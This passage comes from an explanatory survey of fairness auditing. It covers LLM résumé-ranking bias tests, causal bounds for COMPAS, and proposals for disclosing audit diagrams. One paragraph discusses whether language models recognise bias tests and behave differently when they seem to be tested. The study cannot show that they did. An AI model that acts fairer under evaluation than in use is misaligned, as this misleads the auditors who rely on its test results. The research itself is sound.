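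List order can make a model look racially biased, especially when it chooses between identical applications. Suppose a model must choose between a Black and a white applicant with the same résumé, and picks whoever is listed first 70 percent of the time. If the white applicant is listed first in 60 percent of the requests, the model will choose white applicants 54 percent of the time (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30) and Black applicants 46 percent. If each is listed first equally often, the gap disappears.

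Vohra and Ravikiran therefore varied the order of the applications evenly and let the models declare a tie. The models always declared a tie when four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not reflect special caution about race. The study's evidence on rankings comes from sets in which the applications differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The study never forced the models to rank identical applications, so it does not show whether a forced choice would reveal a preference.

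A model may also respond differently if a request looks like a test for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier requests and asked what they were for, first with a list of possible answers and then with an open question. The table gives the share of requests that the models described as a test for bias:

| Type of ranking request | Chosen from a list | Open question |
|---|---|---|
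| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of varying quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of varying quality, names of one race | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial comparison, so the models evidently chose "a test for bias" because it was offered as an answer. Their answers to the open question suggest that they usually recognised the obvious tests and rarely the disguised ones. This does not show that recognition caused the ties, since the obvious tests were also the ones with identical applications. Real applicants seldom send identical applications, so the disguised sets are a better guide to how a model would behave in use.

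Among applications that appeared under both Black and white names, one new wording of the instructions changed the racial difference in ratings by only 0.01 points. The effect had at first seemed much larger, with applications under Black names rated 0.32 points lower, because the sets of applications under Black and white names were by chance no longer equally good in this part of the study. An audit that randomises names must therefore check that every smaller comparison it reports is still balanced.

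These results apply to five models given short instructions and invented applications. Names may be a weaker signal of race than dialect or a photograph, and an employer's own instructions could introduce a bias that is absent from the standard test.

### Bounds from past scores

Outsiders often cannot run a company's software and have only its past scores. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, presents a method for computing bounds that suits this situation. They tested it on simulated records and then applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS overestimated risk more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

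Given a causal diagram, the method generates thousands of complete causal models that fit both the diagram and the data but have different hidden causes. It calculates the effects in each model and uses the range that contains 95 percent of the results as the bounds. The Berkeley bounds follow the same principle but include every possible value.

Rho and colleagues divide each gap in the chance of a high COMPAS score into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the charge and criminal record, and a part that comes from hidden common causes. In percentage points, the contributions are:

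| Comparison | Raw gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus others | +25 | 0 | 0 | +23 to +28 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to +32 |
| Men minus women | +6 | 0 | −2 to +17 | −13 to +15 |

The result for race looks precise because its two zeros come from the diagram, which has no path of arrows from race to the score. With no such path, the whole gap must come from hidden common causes, such as the area where a person lives, so the range of 23 to 28 points is just the raw gap with an allowance for sampling error.

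Someone who believed that biased judges give Black people longer criminal records would add an arrow from race to criminal record and could get a different split. Rho and colleagues use this possibility as an example when explaining their method, but their diagram for COMPAS excludes it. For age and sex, the diagram allows more possibilities, and the ranges are mostly wide.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) develops methods for measuring how unfair a tool could be if the assumed causal diagram omits hidden confounding up to a stated strength.

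### Making auditors state their assumptions

Because conclusions about discrimination depend so much on the causal diagram, two proposals from 2026 would require auditors or companies to disclose it. Zanna and colleagues propose a "Causal Card" to accompany any claim about fairness. It would record the diagrams considered, the main assumptions, anything important missing from the data, and whether the conclusion is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved.

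Their income example shows why this could help. One of the three programs they tried found no path from race to salary, and an auditor who used only that program might report that race does not affect salary. The card would instead record that one method found no path, that the other programs produced different diagrams, and that the data did not include discrimination or inherited wealth. The card cannot show which diagram is right, but another expert could see what to challenge.

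Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, want institutions to commit to a diagram before they start using a tool, marking which paths from group to decision are acceptable. Every decision record would carry a digital fingerprint of the diagram, so a lender accused of sex discrimination could not later redraw it to make the disputed path acceptable.

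An institution could still commit to the wrong diagram. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested their method on artificial loan applications, using a system that discriminated directly by sex. They measured the share of decisions that would change if the applicant's sex changed but affected the decision only through the forbidden paths. With the correct diagram, the share was 43 percent. When they removed the arrow from sex to the decision, it fell to 1.2 percent, although the data still contained the discrimination. Adding an unnecessary arrow to the correct diagram raised the share only slightly, to 44.5 percent.

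An auditor with access to the tool could catch that omission without relying on the institution's diagram, by changing only the sex on an application and running the tool again. If the decision changes, the diagram needs an arrow from sex to the decision. But the auditor cannot use this test to check arrows that describe what happened before the application, such as whether being a woman lowered the applicant's credit score.
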